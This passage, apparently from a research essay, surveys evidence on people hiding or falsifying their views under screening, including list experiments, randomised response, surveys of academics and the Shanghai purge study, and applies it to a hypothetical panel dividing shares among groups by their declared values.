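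Navalny is the exception, and his case strengthens the argument for deflation. He had just returned to Russia and been imprisoned, so one would expect people to be afraid to say they supported him. Yet if the lists were accurate, Russians were candid about him while lying about Castro, Brezhnev and Grudinin. If the lists instead lowered everyone's figures, his real support was higher than the direct question suggested, which is consistent with people being afraid to admit it. Frye and colleagues think on balance that Putin was roughly as popular as the polls implied, though they can't be certain. They also accept that deflation may differ between politicians, in which case these lists couldn't measure anyone's popularity.

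Without the placebo lists, the researchers might have reported widespread preference falsification with some confidence. A panel using this method should therefore also test it on something nobody would hide, such as a fondness for chess.

### Whether hiding is usually large

Blair and colleagues found 487 list experiments conducted up to the end of 2017. Of these, 264 had both a list estimate and a direct one, and the original researchers had expected people to misreport. The table gives the averages for those 264 in percentage points. A positive gap means that more people claimed something when asked directly than the lists implied, and a negative gap means that fewer admitted to it.

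| Subject | Expected misreporting | Average gap | 95% interval | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selling one's vote | Too few admit it | −8 | −13 to −4 | 19 |
| Having voted | Too many claim it | +7 | −1 to +14 | 10 |
| Racial prejudice | Too few admit it | +4 | −2 to +9 | 9 |
| Religious prejudice | Too few admit it | −1 | −7 to +4 | 12 |
| Hostility to gay people | Too few admit it | −1 | −8 to +6 | 16 |
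| Goodwill towards gay people | Too many claim it | −2 | −19 to +14 | 5 |
| Support for an authoritarian regime | Too many claim it | +14 | +7 to +21 | 21 |
| Opposition to an authoritarian regime | Too few admit it | −8 | −16 to 0 | 13 |
| All subjects | Too few admit it | −4 | −5 to −2 | 196 |
| All subjects | Too many claim it | +12 | +8 to +15 | 68 |

The reviewers concluded that people usually misreport by less than 10 points, and were surprised to find so little misreporting about prejudice. The gaps are larger and vary widely where a government can punish the wrong answer. About half of the true gaps in reported support for authoritarian regimes probably lie between 5 and 24 points. A panel that can take away a group's whole future seems more like such a government than like an interviewer who might disapprove, so the figures for authoritarian regimes are probably the better guide.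 This is an inference, since none of these studies involved an exclusion rule.

But a small gap in percentage points doesn't mean that few of the people with something to hide are hiding it. When people conceal a value,

gap = share who hold the value × fraction of holders who deny it

If 10 percent of people hold a value, the gap is 5 points when half of them deny it and 10 when they all do. The average gap of 4 points for things people are reluctant to admit could therefore mean that a few of the people with something common to hide are hiding it, or that many of those with something rare are, and dissenting values will often be rare.

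List experiments are also bad at finding small gaps. Blair and colleagues calculate that a typical list experiment with 2,000 people has a standard error of 4.1 points, compared with 1.1 for a direct question. Matching the direct question's precision would take about 28,000 people. With 1,000 respondents, comparing the two methods would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap only if it exceeded 16 points. The reviewers therefore warn that their findings mostly rule out average gaps of 10 or 15 points and don't prove that there are no smaller ones.

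Artificial deflation also casts doubt on these averages. If lists tend to give figures that are too low, the review overstates how many people falsely claim to support a dictator and understates how many hide something shameful. Deflation might also explain why more people admitted to racial prejudice when asked directly than the lists implied. The reviewers could check 166 list experiments for signs that adding the sensitive item had changed answers to the other items, and 160 passed. This is only moderately reassuring, because the Russian lists also showed little sign of trouble in other checks before the placebos revealed the deflation.

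### Randomised response

In *Randomized Response*, Warner (1965) suggested protecting respondents by adding chance to each answer. The respondent spins a spinner that the interviewer can't see. It points to "I hold this value" with probability p and to "I do not hold this value" otherwise. She says only whether that statement is true of her, so the interviewer can't tell whether a "yes" comes from someone who holds the value or someone who doesn't. Later versions replaced the spinner with a pack of cards or coloured marbles (*Some Questions on Randomized Response Technique*, 2017).

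The researcher knows how often the spinner points each way, which is enough to work back to the share of people who hold the value. Call that share s. A holder says "yes" when the spinner points to the first statement, and everyone else says "yes" when it points to the second, so the expected share of "yes" answers is

y = p × s + (1 − p) × (1 − s) = (1 − p) + (2p − 1) × s

Rearranging this gives Warner's estimator, where y is now the share of "yes" answers that the researcher actually observes:

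estimated s = (y − (1 − p)) / (2p − 1)

The method is equivalent to asking directly if p is 1, and the answers provide no information if p is 0.5, because holders and non-holders are then equally likely to say "yes".

The precision of the estimate depends on its variance, which is the square of the standard error. With n independent respondents, the observed share of "yes" answers has a variance of y(1 − y)/n. The estimator divides that share by (2p − 1), so its variance is divided by the square of the same number:

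variance = y(1 − y) / (n × (2p − 1)²)

Substituting the formula for y splits this into two parts:

variance = s(1 − s)/n + p(1 − p) / (n × (2p − 1)²)

The first part is the ordinary error from asking a sample of people. The second is the noise from the spinner.

Suppose there are 1,000 respondents, 10 percent of them hold the value, and p is 0.7. The expected share of "yes" answers is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9, or 0.34. The variance of the estimate is 0.34 × 0.66 / (1,000 × 0.16), or about 0.0014, so the standard error is about 3.7 percentage points. An estimate of 10 percent would be compatible with anything from about 3 to 17 percent. If everyone answered a direct question honestly, the variance would be 0.1 × 0.9 / 1,000, or 0.00009, and the standard error about 0.9 points. The researcher would need nearly 16 times as many respondents to be as precise with the spinner.

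Surveys use a spinner because people don't answer the direct question honestly. If everyone who held the value answered truthfully when using the spinner, but some denied it when asked directly, the spinner would give the more accurate estimate on average once more than about 37 percent of holders denied it. With 10,000 respondents, that threshold would drop to about 12 percent, because a larger sample reduces random error but not the bias from false denials.

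The method also fails if people cheat. With p at 0.7, a "yes" raises the probability that a respondent holds the value from 10 percent to 21 percent, while a "no" lowers it to under 5 percent. A frightened respondent is safer saying "no" whatever the spinner shows. If half the holders always said "no" and everyone else followed the instructions, the estimate would fall from 10 percent to about 1 percent. If all the holders did, it would fall to −7.5 percent. A researcher with a large sample would know from a negative estimate that something had gone wrong, but could easily believe an estimate of 1 percent.

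Setting the spinner to 0.85 would cut the standard error to 1.9 points, but it would protect respondents less, because a "yes" would then mean a 39 percent chance that the respondent holds the value.

In Mississippi, Rosenfeld and colleagues compared several indirect methods with the official count. In their version of randomised response, a randomising device determined whether people should answer truthfully or give a set answer. This method did better than the list experiment, which did better than the direct question. In the best cases, its bias was a tenth as large as the direct question's. More people refused to answer than with the other indirect methods, though fewer than with the direct question. Respondents had a practice round, which the researchers think was important. Even so, Blair, Imai and Zhou (2015), in *Design and Analysis of the Randomized Response Technique*, found surprisingly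 few applications of the method half a century after Warner proposed it.

### When the respondents are groups

Researchers designed these methods for surveys of individuals, so what follows about groups is inference. The most obvious difficulty is that there may be few groups. A panel that asked every group directly and got honest answers would have no sampling error, but a spinner adds noise even if every group takes part. In the example with 1,000 groups, 100 of which held a dissenting value, a spinner set at 0.7 would leave a standard error of 36 groups. With 50 groups, 5 of which held the value, the standard error would be about 8 groups, too large for the estimate to be of any use.

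Groups are also easier to recognise than people. If neighbours already suspect the contentment group, they could easily identify it from an anonymous form that describes a life without ambition or unfinished projects. Tick-boxes would disguise the author better, but they can only count values that somebody has thought to list. Even a count that identifies nobody might be dangerous. If the panel learned that five groups loved contentment when none had declared it, it might start examining every group that had asked for pleasant planets.

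Someone must also answer for the group, probably a leader who helped write its declaration. A leader who has told the panel that the group loves art has good reason to tell a researcher the same. She may also be wrong about what the members want, especially if they disagree with one another.

One could ask the members instead. There are a few thousand of them, enough for a spinner to work well, but the result could expose the group. Suppose 3,000 members use a spinner set at 0.7 and 95 percent of them love contentment. The researcher couldn't tell what any one member wanted, but could estimate the share who love contentment with a standard error of about 2 points. Because the panel excludes groups, the members would have exposed what they were trying to protect, and any who understood this would have a reason to cheat.

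A researcher could prevent this by mixing members of many groups and not recording which group each belongs to. This would give a decent estimate of how many people love contentment, but it wouldn't show whether they formed one large group, a hundred small ones or a scattered minority in groups devoted to something else. The panel would need to know this to divide anything among them.

### Choosing a method

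The choice depends first on whom the respondents fear. If they fear their neighbours or the person asking, Blair and colleagues suggest that secret ballots and similar precautions may be best, because they reduce fear without adding noise. If groups fear the panel itself, an unsigned form that the panel collects won't reassure them. They would need either a method that adds noise or an outside body that keeps their answers from the panel.

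According to the *Errata On Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)*, a standard list experiment gives a more accurate estimate than a direct question only if the gap due to hiding exceeds 5.6 percentage points with 1,000 respondents, or 3.9 with 2,000. If 10 percent of respondents hold a value, a gap of 5.6 points means that more than half of them are hiding it. Giving each person two lists, with the sensitive item on only one, roughly halves the variance. This would help a researcher who can survey thousands of individuals, but not one with 50 groups.

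For a few dozen groups, the best option is probably to have outsiders whom the groups trust survey them anonymously, then compare the answers with what the same groups declared to the panel. If 3 groups declare a love of contentment and 9 tick it in the survey, a drafter can take 6 as roughly the minimum number hiding it, since any that distrusted the outsiders would have hidden it from them too.

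## What happened where institutions screened people's views

Nobody has yet run a panel like the one that the contentment group faced. But governments and universities have often screened individuals for their opinions, and researchers have sometimes measured the response. Some people kept quiet, while others claimed to agree with the authorities. A panel that makes every group declare its values leaves little room for keeping quiet, so evidence of pretended agreement is more useful here, though it is much scarcer than evidence of silence.

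### American social scientists in 1955

From 1948 to the mid-1950s, American legislators and university boards tried to rid colleges of communists. They questioned professors about their politics and their friends' politics, and imposed loyalty oaths. Professors who failed these tests could lose their jobs. Robert Hutchins, a former president of the University of Chicago, argued in 1954 that the number of dismissals didn't matter, because a few were enough to intimidate everyone else. He believed the whole profession was already afraid. The Fund for the Republic, a foundation he ran that defended free inquiry, paid for a survey to find out whether professors were afraid.

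*Paul Lazarsfeld and the Limited Effect of McCarthyism on the Academic Mind* (Tiede, 2022) describes a study directed by the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld. In the spring of 1955, its 155 interviewers questioned 2,451 social scientists at 165 colleges and universities. Wagner Thielens, a doctoral student who joined Lazarsfeld that summer, co-wrote the resulting book. Seven of the questions dealt with worries and precautions, such as whether professors worried that a student might pass on a warped version of their political views, and whether they had toned down any recent writing to avoid controversy.

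About half the professors reported neither worries nor precautions. A third were worried but had taken no precautions, and a sixth, or roughly 400 people, were worried and had taken some. This is far from a whole profession in fear, and Lazarsfeld seems to have expected more. Two reviewers, Herbert Kelman and Angus Campbell, disagreed about whether the survey supported Hutchins. Some professors would tone down their writing in any decade, and nobody had asked these questions before the investigations began, so the survey can't show how many did so because of the investigations.

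Comparisons between professors are more informative. Lazarsfeld and Thielens felt they could not ask professors directly about left-wing views, so they asked about tolerance instead, including whether a college should dismiss a teacher who admitted to being a communist. Among the social scientists, 35 percent thought a communist professor should keep his job, compared with 6 percent of the general public in an earlier survey. The more tolerant professors were also more apprehensive.

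If communism was the forbidden value, tolerance of communists was a dissenting value that investigators could easily mistake for it. The result fits Golman's prediction that people hide their opinions most when those opinions resemble the ones an authority is looking for. It doesn't prove the prediction, because the interviewers never asked the professors whether they were communists, and some of the tolerant ones may have been.

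The suspects included Samuel Stouffer, a Harvard sociologist who advised on the survey. He was an unlikely subversive, since he had directed research on American soldiers during the Second World War and his daughter remembered him as intensely patriotic. He came under suspicion while preparing a study of public attitudes to communism. His security clearance was threatened, but Harvard did not dismiss him.

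Apprehension was higher at better colleges, as one would expect from their professors' greater tolerance, but it fell again at the very best ones. Stouffer also suggested a reason for this fall, which was that administrators at the very best colleges were more willing to protect their staff. If he was right, people with good reason to hide their views will hide them less when they trust the institution above them. However, Lazarsfeld and Thielens never measured how well administrators protected their staff. They drew a chart of the administrative failings that would account for their other findings, and Lazarsfeld later wrote that protection would have been a better subject for the study than fear.

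These answers are mostly evidence that people kept quiet. A professor who tones down an article may leave out a claim, which is self-censorship, or endorse a milder position than her own, which is preference falsification, as when Rasmusen's woman wants 30 and says 50. The question doesn't distinguish between the two. Loyalty oaths did demand a declaration, but the survey doesn't count the people who signed one falsely. It also missed anyone who had already lost a job, or who had left, as Sidgwick did, because they could not meet the condition.

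Tiede found in the same data that the sampled members of the American Association of University Professors (AAUP) were almost evenly split over dismissing an admitted communist, with 40.0 percent in favour and 40.3 percent against. Nearly a fifth could not or would not say. Some of them may have been hiding an opinion, and others may not have had one. Tiede used these figures to correct historians' usual claim that timid leaders held back an active membership between 1950 and 1955, when most of the political dismissals took place and the AAUP published no investigations of colleges.

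### Whether professors hide more today

*Silence in the Classroom* (Honeycutt, 2024) repeated the question about toning down one's writing. It reports a survey for the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), an American free-speech organisation.

| | 1955 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 2,451 social scientists | 6,269 academics from all departments that teach undergraduates |
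| Institutions | 165 colleges and universities | 55, including most elite private universities and many flagship state ones |
| Method | Interview | Online form |
| Had toned down their writing | 9% | 35% |

FIRE (2024) concluded that self-censorship on American campuses was four times worse than at the height of the McCarthy era. The ratio is right for this one question, but the samples aren't comparable. The 1955 survey covered only social scientists, on the assumption that they were under the most threat, while Honeycutt included chemists and musicians. The mix of institutions also differed, which matters because apprehension in 1955 depended on the kind of college. Professors may also have been less willing to admit caution to an interviewer in 1955 than on an online form.

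The response rate is the biggest problem. Honeycutt emailed 112,510 academics and 5.57 percent took part, which is normal for surveys of this kind. Suppose that everyone who ignored the email was like the professors of 1955, and only 9 percent of them had toned down their writing. The true figure for 2024 would then be

0.0557 × 35% + 0.9443 × 9% ≈ 10%

There is no evidence that the people who didn't reply were so relaxed. Academics with a grievance may have been more eager to answer, but frightened ones may have decided not to. One professor told Honeycutt that it had taken them two weeks to find the courage to fill in the form.

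History News Network's *Sociologists more worried today about academic freedom than in McCarthy era* describes a closer match. The sociologist Neil Gross surveyed social scientists and found that about a third had felt a threat to their academic freedom, compared with a fifth in 1955. This suggests a real increase, though one much smaller than fourfold, and people who feel threatened don't necessarily hide anything. The results also depend heavily on how the question is worded. Half of the 1955 sample counted as apprehensive on the seven-question scale, but only 9 percent had toned down their writing. An earlier release by FIRE (2023) compared that 9 percent with the one in four academics who said they were very or extremely likely to self-censor in academic publications, although the two figures come from different questions.

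Comparisons within the 2024 sample avoid some of these difficulties. Of the conservative academics, 55 percent said they at least occasionally hid their political views to keep their jobs, compared with 17 percent of the liberals. Academics without tenure, whom a university can dismiss more easily, hid their views more than those with it. Kuran's model predicts both results, because conservatives are a minority in most departments and people without tenure have more to lose. But academics variously feared students, colleagues, administrators and politicians rather than a single rule, so the survey can't show how much they would hide if only a formal rule threatened them.

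Honeycutt defined self-censorship for respondents as refraining from sharing views out of fear of the consequences. Most of the survey is therefore about silence again, though an academic who "hides" her politics to keep her job might also be pretending to hold different views.

### A purge in Shanghai

Jiang and Yang (2013), in *Lying or Believing?*, looked for pretended agreement in a national social survey conducted in Shanghai in 2006. While interviews were under way, on the evening of 25 September, Chinese television announced that the Communist Party had dismissed Chen Liangyu, its chief in the city, and was investigating him for corruption. Chen was a local man who had been popular as mayor. The Chinese press condemned him, while most foreign reports described a power struggle between the national leadership and a rival faction based in Shanghai. The interviewers spoke to 119 residents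 before the announcement and 281 after it.

The purge reminded these residents that the authorities were watching for disloyalty, although nobody had drawn up a rule for screening them. People who seemed disloyal could fear for their careers or expect harassment from neighbours eager to prove their own loyalty.

Three statements in the survey plainly tested support for the government: that following the government can never be wrong, that China needs no more democracy as long as the economy grows, and that people must respect the government's decisions over a court's. Jiang and Yang compared the answers with those to three less sensitive questions about how happy residents were, whether courts always agree with the government in major cases, and which group had benefited most in the past ten years.

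Residents who believed the official story should have been pleased that the party had caught a crook. They might have thought better of the courts, and they should have been more likely to name government officials as the group that had gained the most. Residents who saw a political purge should have become unhappier and more cynical about the courts, but they had no reason to change their minds about how much officials had gained.

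To separate the effect of the purge from anything else that changed that autumn, Jiang and Yang subtracted the change in other provinces from the change in Shanghai:

effect = (Shanghai after − Shanghai before) − (elsewhere after − elsewhere before)

They also adjusted for differences between the people interviewed before and after. The results are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers vary.

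| Answers | Effect of the purge |
|---|---|
| Each direct question about support | +0.14 to +0.32 |
| Direct questions combined | up to +0.35 |
| Happiness | −0.51 |
| Belief that courts are independent | −0.42 |
| Naming officials as the main beneficiaries | +0.10 (could be chance) |
| Indirect questions combined | −0.5 to −0.6 |

After the purge, residents professed more loyalty to the government but appeared to feel less of it. If answers follow a bell curve, the rise of 0.35 standard deviations in professed loyalty would move a typical resident from the 50th percentile to about the 64th. The fall of 0.5 in felt loyalty would move her to about the 31st.

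Jiang and Yang found that after the purge, residents whose indirect answers were unexpectedly negative tended to give unexpectedly loyal direct answers. There was no clear sign of this before the purge. This suggests that some residents were hiding their views, not just that some had sincerely become more loyal while others had become less happy. Jiang and Yang also considered whether residents had come to admire the national leadership for its strength. If so, residents should have wanted the state to run more industries or felt more hopeful about their own finances, and neither happened.

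Sincere loyalty shouldn't depend on who is asking, so the interviewers' ages provide some of the best evidence that some support was insincere. Jiang and Yang found that after the purge, residents expressed more support to older interviewers, who were easier to mistake for officials than a student would be. They found no such link before the purge.

The indirect questions are less convincing as a measure of what people thought. Jiang and Yang call the combined answers "actual support", but a resident could be miserable about losing a good mayor, or worried that the capital would now punish Shanghai, and still believe that following the government can never be wrong. So the fall of 0.5 or more probably includes some sadness and worry unrelated to dissent. The direct questions were, however, more sensitive than the indirect ones. In an online test with 311 people, Jiang and Yang asked some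 for their real answers and others for the answers that most people would give. The two sets differed for the direct questions but not for the indirect ones.

The gap grew most among the richest fifth of residents, people with a college education, daily internet users and public employees. It was also large among people in their fifties, who had grown up during the Cultural Revolution. Jiang and Yang think people pretend when they know enough to doubt the official story and have something to lose by saying so. The contrast between public and private employees fits this explanation, because support on the indirect questions fell even further among private employees, but they did not profess any more loyalty than before, perhaps because the state didn't pay their wages. Groups that depend on a panel for their entire share would be more like the public employees.

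### When a stigmatised party enters parliament

One might hope that an institution could undo this kind of hiding by admitting the people it had kept out. Valentim (2021), in *Parliamentary Representation and the Normalization of Radical Right Support*, tested something close to this. Supporters of radical-right parties often face disapproval because the parties break norms against racism. Valentim measured their candour by comparing post-election surveys with official results, much as Rosenfeld and colleagues did in Mississippi:

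reported vote = share of the vote in the survey / official share of the vote

In the surveys, radical-right parties got on average about 80 percent of their official vote share. Valentim found no such shortfall for other parties.

Many countries give a party seats only if its vote passes a legal threshold. In Germany this is 5 percent, so a party with 4.9 percent might win nothing while an almost equally popular party with 5.1 percent enters parliament. Valentim used 80 results for radical-right parties, from 58 elections in 21 countries, to estimate how much passing the threshold changes the share of a party's voters who tell surveys they voted for it. For parties that narrowly missed the threshold, the share was about half. Narrowly passing it raised the share by 37 to 51 percentage points, depending on the statistical method.

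At those rates, a party with 4.9 percent of the real vote would get about 2.5 percent in the survey, while a party with 5.1 percent would get between 4.4 and 5.2 percent. Anyone who relied on the surveys would think the second party was about twice as popular as the first.

Valentim found no similar jump for centre-right or centre-left parties, which is evidence against the explanation that people simply like to say they backed a winner. It is harder to rule out that some people who voted for another party claim to have voted for the radical right once it is in parliament. Valentim points out that this too would mean the stigma had weakened. But some of the increase would then come from new false reports rather than greater honesty.

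A party's entry into parliament might change behaviour by revealing how many others support it, or by suggesting that its views have become acceptable. Valentim leans towards the second explanation. A party needs more votes to pass a high threshold, so if people were responding to the number of supporters, the effect should be stronger where thresholds are high, but it seemed stronger where they are low. The share of people who said they had voted for a successful radical-right party also rose as the weeks went by, perhaps because they were gradually learning that they could say so. Valentim treats both findings as suggestive because there were too few elections for a proper test.

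He also compared how people rated parties from 0 to 10 when they answered an interviewer and when they filled in a form privately. People rated a radical-right party lower in front of an interviewer than in private when the party was outside parliament, but higher when it was inside. Valentim suggests that supporters were euphoric and enjoyed expressing their support. The two groups of respondents may also have differed to begin with, although the result survived adjustments for their characteristics. If the result is right, admitting a group can lead people to overstate their support for it in public, instead of bringing what they say into line with what they think.

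Valentim followed one party, the UK Independence Party (UKIP), over time. It fought several general elections without winning a seat, then took 12.7 percent of the vote and one seat in 2015. Before that, surveys had picked up about three quarters of its voters. That share rose by around 20 points in 2015, relative to the three main parties. Valentim found no comparable change when UKIP came first in the 2014 European election, which suggests that the large growth in its vote was not enough on its own to make supporters bolder.

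An electoral threshold excludes parties that have too few votes, whatever their values. These results therefore show what happens when an institution admits an unpopular group, and are less informative about repealing a rule against the group's beliefs. They also show why someone might hesitate to repeal such a rule. Many people would want it to exclude the xenophobia of some of these parties, and entering parliament may have made the parties' views more respectable as well as making their supporters more candid. In a later book, Valentim argues that a radical-right party's success also encourages more politicians to join it. A drafter who admits a group to get a more accurate count of its supporters may therefore increase their number.

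### Diversity statements

Many American universities have asked job candidates for a statement about diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Some ask what a candidate has done for students from different backgrounds, and others ask for a pledge of commitment to DEI. A hiring committee can use these statements to eliminate applicants before comparing their research.

A candidate who privately disagrees can't safely decline to submit a statement. Honeycutt quotes a professor at the University of California, Davis, where statements were officially voluntary for promotion, who thought that not submitting one would amount to admitting disbelief in the university's policies. A candidate who disagrees can say so and risk rejection, apply elsewhere, or write something insincere. If such a requirement causes hiding, much of the hiding should be preference falsification. Of these cases, this requirement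 is therefore the closest to the declaration that the contentment group had to sign.

The evidence is mostly about whether academics approve of requiring a pledge. In Honeycutt's survey, 50 percent said that universities were rarely or never justified in requiring one from job candidates, and 52 percent said the same about promotion. Nearly all conservatives disapproved. Almost half of liberals said the requirement was often or always justifiable, while a third said it rarely or never was.

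These percentages don't show how many candidates lie, because a professor may care about diversity and still object to a compulsory pledge, while another may approve of the pledge but not believe what she writes in her own. Honeycutt also didn't measure how many applicants the statements eliminated, or how many of those would have been good colleagues. FIRE opposes these requirements and calls them ideological litmus tests, which is another reason to want figures from other sources. It is plausible that the requirements produce insincere statements, but the argument relies on the incentives and a few professors' remarks.

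Universities have also screened people in the opposite political direction. In 2023, Texas A&M University offered the journalist Kathleen McElroy a job running its new journalism programme. Alumni groups and members of the governing board complained about her past work on diversity and her research on race. A dean warned her that people might force the university to fire her, and she withdrew. The university later paid her $1 million to settle the dispute. McElroy could not hide her views, because her opponents judged her by her career rather than a declaration. A younger academic who read about the case might avoid building a similar record.

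### Deporting non-citizens for their views

In early 2025, the US government began arresting and trying to deport non-citizen students and academics who had taken part in pro-Palestinian protests. The American Association of University Professors and the Middle East Studies Association sued that March. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *American Association of University Professors v. Rubio* presents the case from the side of the plaintiffs, whom the institute represents. After a trial in July, Massachusetts federal judge William Young ruled on 30 September 2025 that officials had followed a policy of deporting people for pro-Palestinian views. He found that the policy was meant to chill pro-Palestinian speech and criticism of Israel, and that it violated the First Amendment.

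According to the Washington Examiner's *Judge finds Trump officials unlawfully targeted noncitizens for deportation over Gaza protests*, Secretary of State Marco Rubio relied on a 1952 immigration law for authority. The law allows the government to deport non-citizens whose presence could have serious adverse consequences for foreign policy.

In January 2026, Young declared the policy unconstitutional and set it aside. He also gave members of the two associations a quick way to challenge changes to their immigration status, but an appeals court suspended that part of his order. Both sides have appealed, finished filing their written arguments, and are waiting for a hearing date.

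People risked detention and losing their right to live in the country. The plaintiffs' lawyers say that non-citizens responded by pulling out of academic conferences, staying away from protests and giving up other public advocacy. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Knight Institute Files Notice of Cross-Appeal* (2026) mentions 15 witnesses at the trial, and some of their evidence concerned disruption on campuses. This is good evidence that some people fell silent, but it does not show how many did. The judge's finding about the policy's purpose did not measure its effect either.

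The lawyers do not describe people pretending to support Israel or the government, which fits how the policy worked. Officials were looking for people who had spoken, so a frightened student could protect herself by saying nothing. If the government had made every visa holder declare an opinion on the war, some of the same students might have signed statements they didn't believe.

The plaintiffs also complained that the policy was too vague for anyone to know what it forbade. Columbia Global Freedom of Expression (2025) reports that the court dismissed this claim because the constitutional requirement of clarity does not apply to unwritten policies. But the lack of a written rule presumably made it no easier for students to work out what they could safely say, and that uncertainty can deter permitted speech.

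### How far these cases transfer to groups and permanent shares

These people were all individuals, and one person can hide an opinion fairly easily. A clerk in Shanghai only had to give an interviewer the expected answer. The contentment group has a few thousand members, any of whom might talk, and it would have to teach all of them to praise art. Hiding may therefore be harder for a group than for a professor or a voter. But a group can pay somebody to write a convincing declaration, and its members have a strong reason to keep the secret if they all stand to lose their share.

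The panel might also be less frightening than the authorities in these cases. The Chinese government and the American immigration service could detain people, and neither had published a list of the opinions that would get someone into trouble. A panel with a clear rule and a record of fair decisions might persuade more groups to be candid, much as Stouffer thought good administrators had reassured their professors. But Stouffer's explanation is a conjecture, and a new panel would not yet have a record of fair decisions.

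A share of the long-term future is worth more than a job. The results from Shanghai suggest that people who depend more on an authority pretend more, so a larger prize would probably produce more pretence. The increase might not be proportional, since people who would already lie to keep a job can't do much more than that for a larger prize. None of these studies can show whether the 0.2 and 0.6 in the example with 1,000 groups are realistic.

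Whether the panel's decision is permanent could matter even more than the size of the prize. A professor who kept quiet in 1955 could publish his opinions in 1965, and radical-right voters became more candid once their party had seats. If the panel can never take back the shares it allots, the contentment group could admit what it loves right afterwards. Its neighbours would learn the truth, but too late to affect the division or the deliberation before it. If the panel can revoke a share whenever it discovers a false declaration, the group would have to keep pretending for as long as the panel exists.

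## How hiding distorts the count of who values what

Suppose 5 percent of the groups that come before the panel say they love contentment. If a fraction f of the groups that love it are hiding the fact, then

true share = avowed share / (1 − f)

If no one hides, the true share is 5 percent. If half of them hide, it is 10 percent, and if nine in ten do, it is 50 percent. The panel's files would look the same in all three cases. Statisticians call this an identification problem. Collecting more declarations wouldn't solve it, because even a million wouldn't reveal f.

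The formula assumes that no group falsely claims to love contentment. Its estimate also becomes more sensitive to f as hiding spreads. Raising f from 0 to 10 percent raises the estimated true share from 5 to about 5.6 percent, while raising f from 80 to 90 percent raises it from 25 to 50 percent. The count is therefore least reliable for the values that groups are most afraid to admit they hold.

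Hiding can even make the less common of two values look more common. Suppose 15 percent of groups say they love solitude, which hardly anyone minds, and 5 percent say they love contentment. If a tenth of the groups that love solitude hide it, their true share is about 17 percent. If three quarters of the groups that love contentment hide it, their true share is 20 percent, although solitude has three times as many open supporters. Trends are just as ambiguous. If the share of groups that openly love contentment rose from 5 to 8 percent over a century, more groups might have come to love it, or the same 20 percent might have become less afraid to say so.

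A panel that knew f was one half could double the number of groups that admit to the value and get the total right. It still wouldn't know which of the groups claiming to love art were hiding the value. It could use the total to decide how much territory to reserve for a way of life, but not which groups should live there. The panel will also seldom know f, which depends on how frightened groups are. An anonymous survey could at best give a lower limit on f.

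### Why visibility makes behaviour harder to read

In their model, Ali and Bénabou (2020), in *Image versus Information*, worked out what an authority should do when it doesn't know how much people care about their reputations. The authority might be a government, a charity or a firm. It wants people to contribute to something that benefits everyone, and it wants to learn how much they value that thing so that it can decide how much to spend on it. Publicity is a cheap way to get people to contribute, since they give more when others are watching. The model has four steps:

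1. The authority decides how visible each person's contribution will be. Call this x.
2. Each person privately knows how public-spirited she is, how much she values this particular project, and how much she cares about her image.
3. She decides what to give, expecting observers to judge her public spirit by it.
4. The authority sees the average contribution, adds whatever it has learned from other sources, and decides what to spend.

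When people really do differ in what they value, and not just in what they know, the average works out as

average contribution = average public spirit + θ + xξ × μ

Here θ is the average value that people place on the project, which the authority wants to learn, and μ is their average concern for their image. ξ is how much an extra unit of giving improves observers' opinion of the giver. The authority knows the average public spirit and can calculate xξ.

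If it also knew μ, it could subtract the last term and recover θ exactly, however much publicity it used. But the force of shame is hard to predict. It depends on gossip, on social media and on how easily people can avoid those who disapprove of them. The authority has to use its best guess of μ, and its estimate of θ is then wrong by

error = xξ × (μ − best guess of μ)

Suppose concern for image averages 10, with a standard deviation of 2. If xξ is 1, publicity raises the average contribution by 10 and the typical error is 2. If xξ is 3, publicity raises the average contribution by 30 but the typical error is 6, so the authority can't get the larger benefit without the larger error.

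It should respond by relying less on what it sees. If its other information would leave it with a typical error of 2, the weight it should give to the average contribution is

weight = 2² / (2² + typical error²)

which is a half when xξ is 1 and a tenth when xξ is 3. By then, changes in what people give mostly reflect changes in how much they mind embarrassment.

Ali and Bénabou conclude that even a benevolent authority that could publicize people's behavior at no cost should leave them some privacy. The best level of visibility is above zero but below what the authority would choose if it could learn μ afterwards. They add that a fast-changing society should generally have more privacy than a static one. A long reflection would be a fast-changing society if it worked, because its purpose is to change people's minds.

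They also argue that laws fall behind when stigma governs what people do. One of their examples is the US Supreme Court's 2015 ruling on same-sex marriage. The Court described how same-sex couples had begun to live more openly, and how public debate and changing attitudes followed.

Applying this to a panel is an inference, and the fit is imperfect. In the model, publicity leads people to fund parks and schools. False declarations produce little that is useful beyond an occasional museum, so the panel would lose information and get less in return. Ali and Bénabou also assume that concern for image is unrelated to what people value, but contentment groups have far more to fear from the panel than art lovers do. They also acknowledge that when many people would otherwise behave identically, more publicity can sometimes reveal more by leading them to behave differently.

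### Students who expected others to read their answers

In *Political Correctness, Social Image, and Information Transmission*, Braghieri (2024) measured how much information people lose this way. Between 2019 and 2023, 1,699 undergraduates at two University of California campuses rated their agreement with statements from 0 to 10. Some statements were about sensitive subjects, such as reparations for slavery, illegal immigration and Confederate statues, and others were about less sensitive ones, such as school uniforms and import tariffs. Half the students, chosen at random, answered anonymously. Braghieri told the rest that about 200 fellow students would see their individual answers, and in the last round he also showed them their own names on the screen.

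The public answers were slightly closer to the opinions that students considered acceptable on campus. Braghieri's appendix reports a gap of about 0.13 standard deviations, barely large enough to distinguish from chance. On any one statement, the average moved by 0.1 to 0.3 points out of 10. There was no such gap for the dull statements. In a working paper with the same title, Braghieri (2021) had reported a gap of 0.24 standard deviations from the first 320 students, so the later rounds roughly halved the estimate.

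Public answers also revealed less about each student than private answers did, which these averages don't show. Braghieri couldn't observe private opinions directly, so he tested how well the answers predicted things that ought to go with those opinions. In 2023, for example, students could donate to Athlete Ally, which campaigns for transgender women to take part in women's sports. Given one student who donated and one who didn't, a prediction based on private answers about transgender athletes would pick out the donor 83 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for public answers and 50 percent for guessing.

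| What the answers were used to predict | Private answers | Public answers |
|---|---|---|
| Donating to Athlete Ally, from the statement on transgender athletes | 83% | 73% |
| Being a Democrat, from all the sensitive statements | 82% | 75% |
| Being a Democrat, from the dull statements | 57% | 60% (difference could be chance) |

Braghieri also calculated mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Orlando reports in *Political Opinions Under Pressure*, an article published by Braghieri's university, that public answers were 30 to 50 percent less informative than private ones by this measure.

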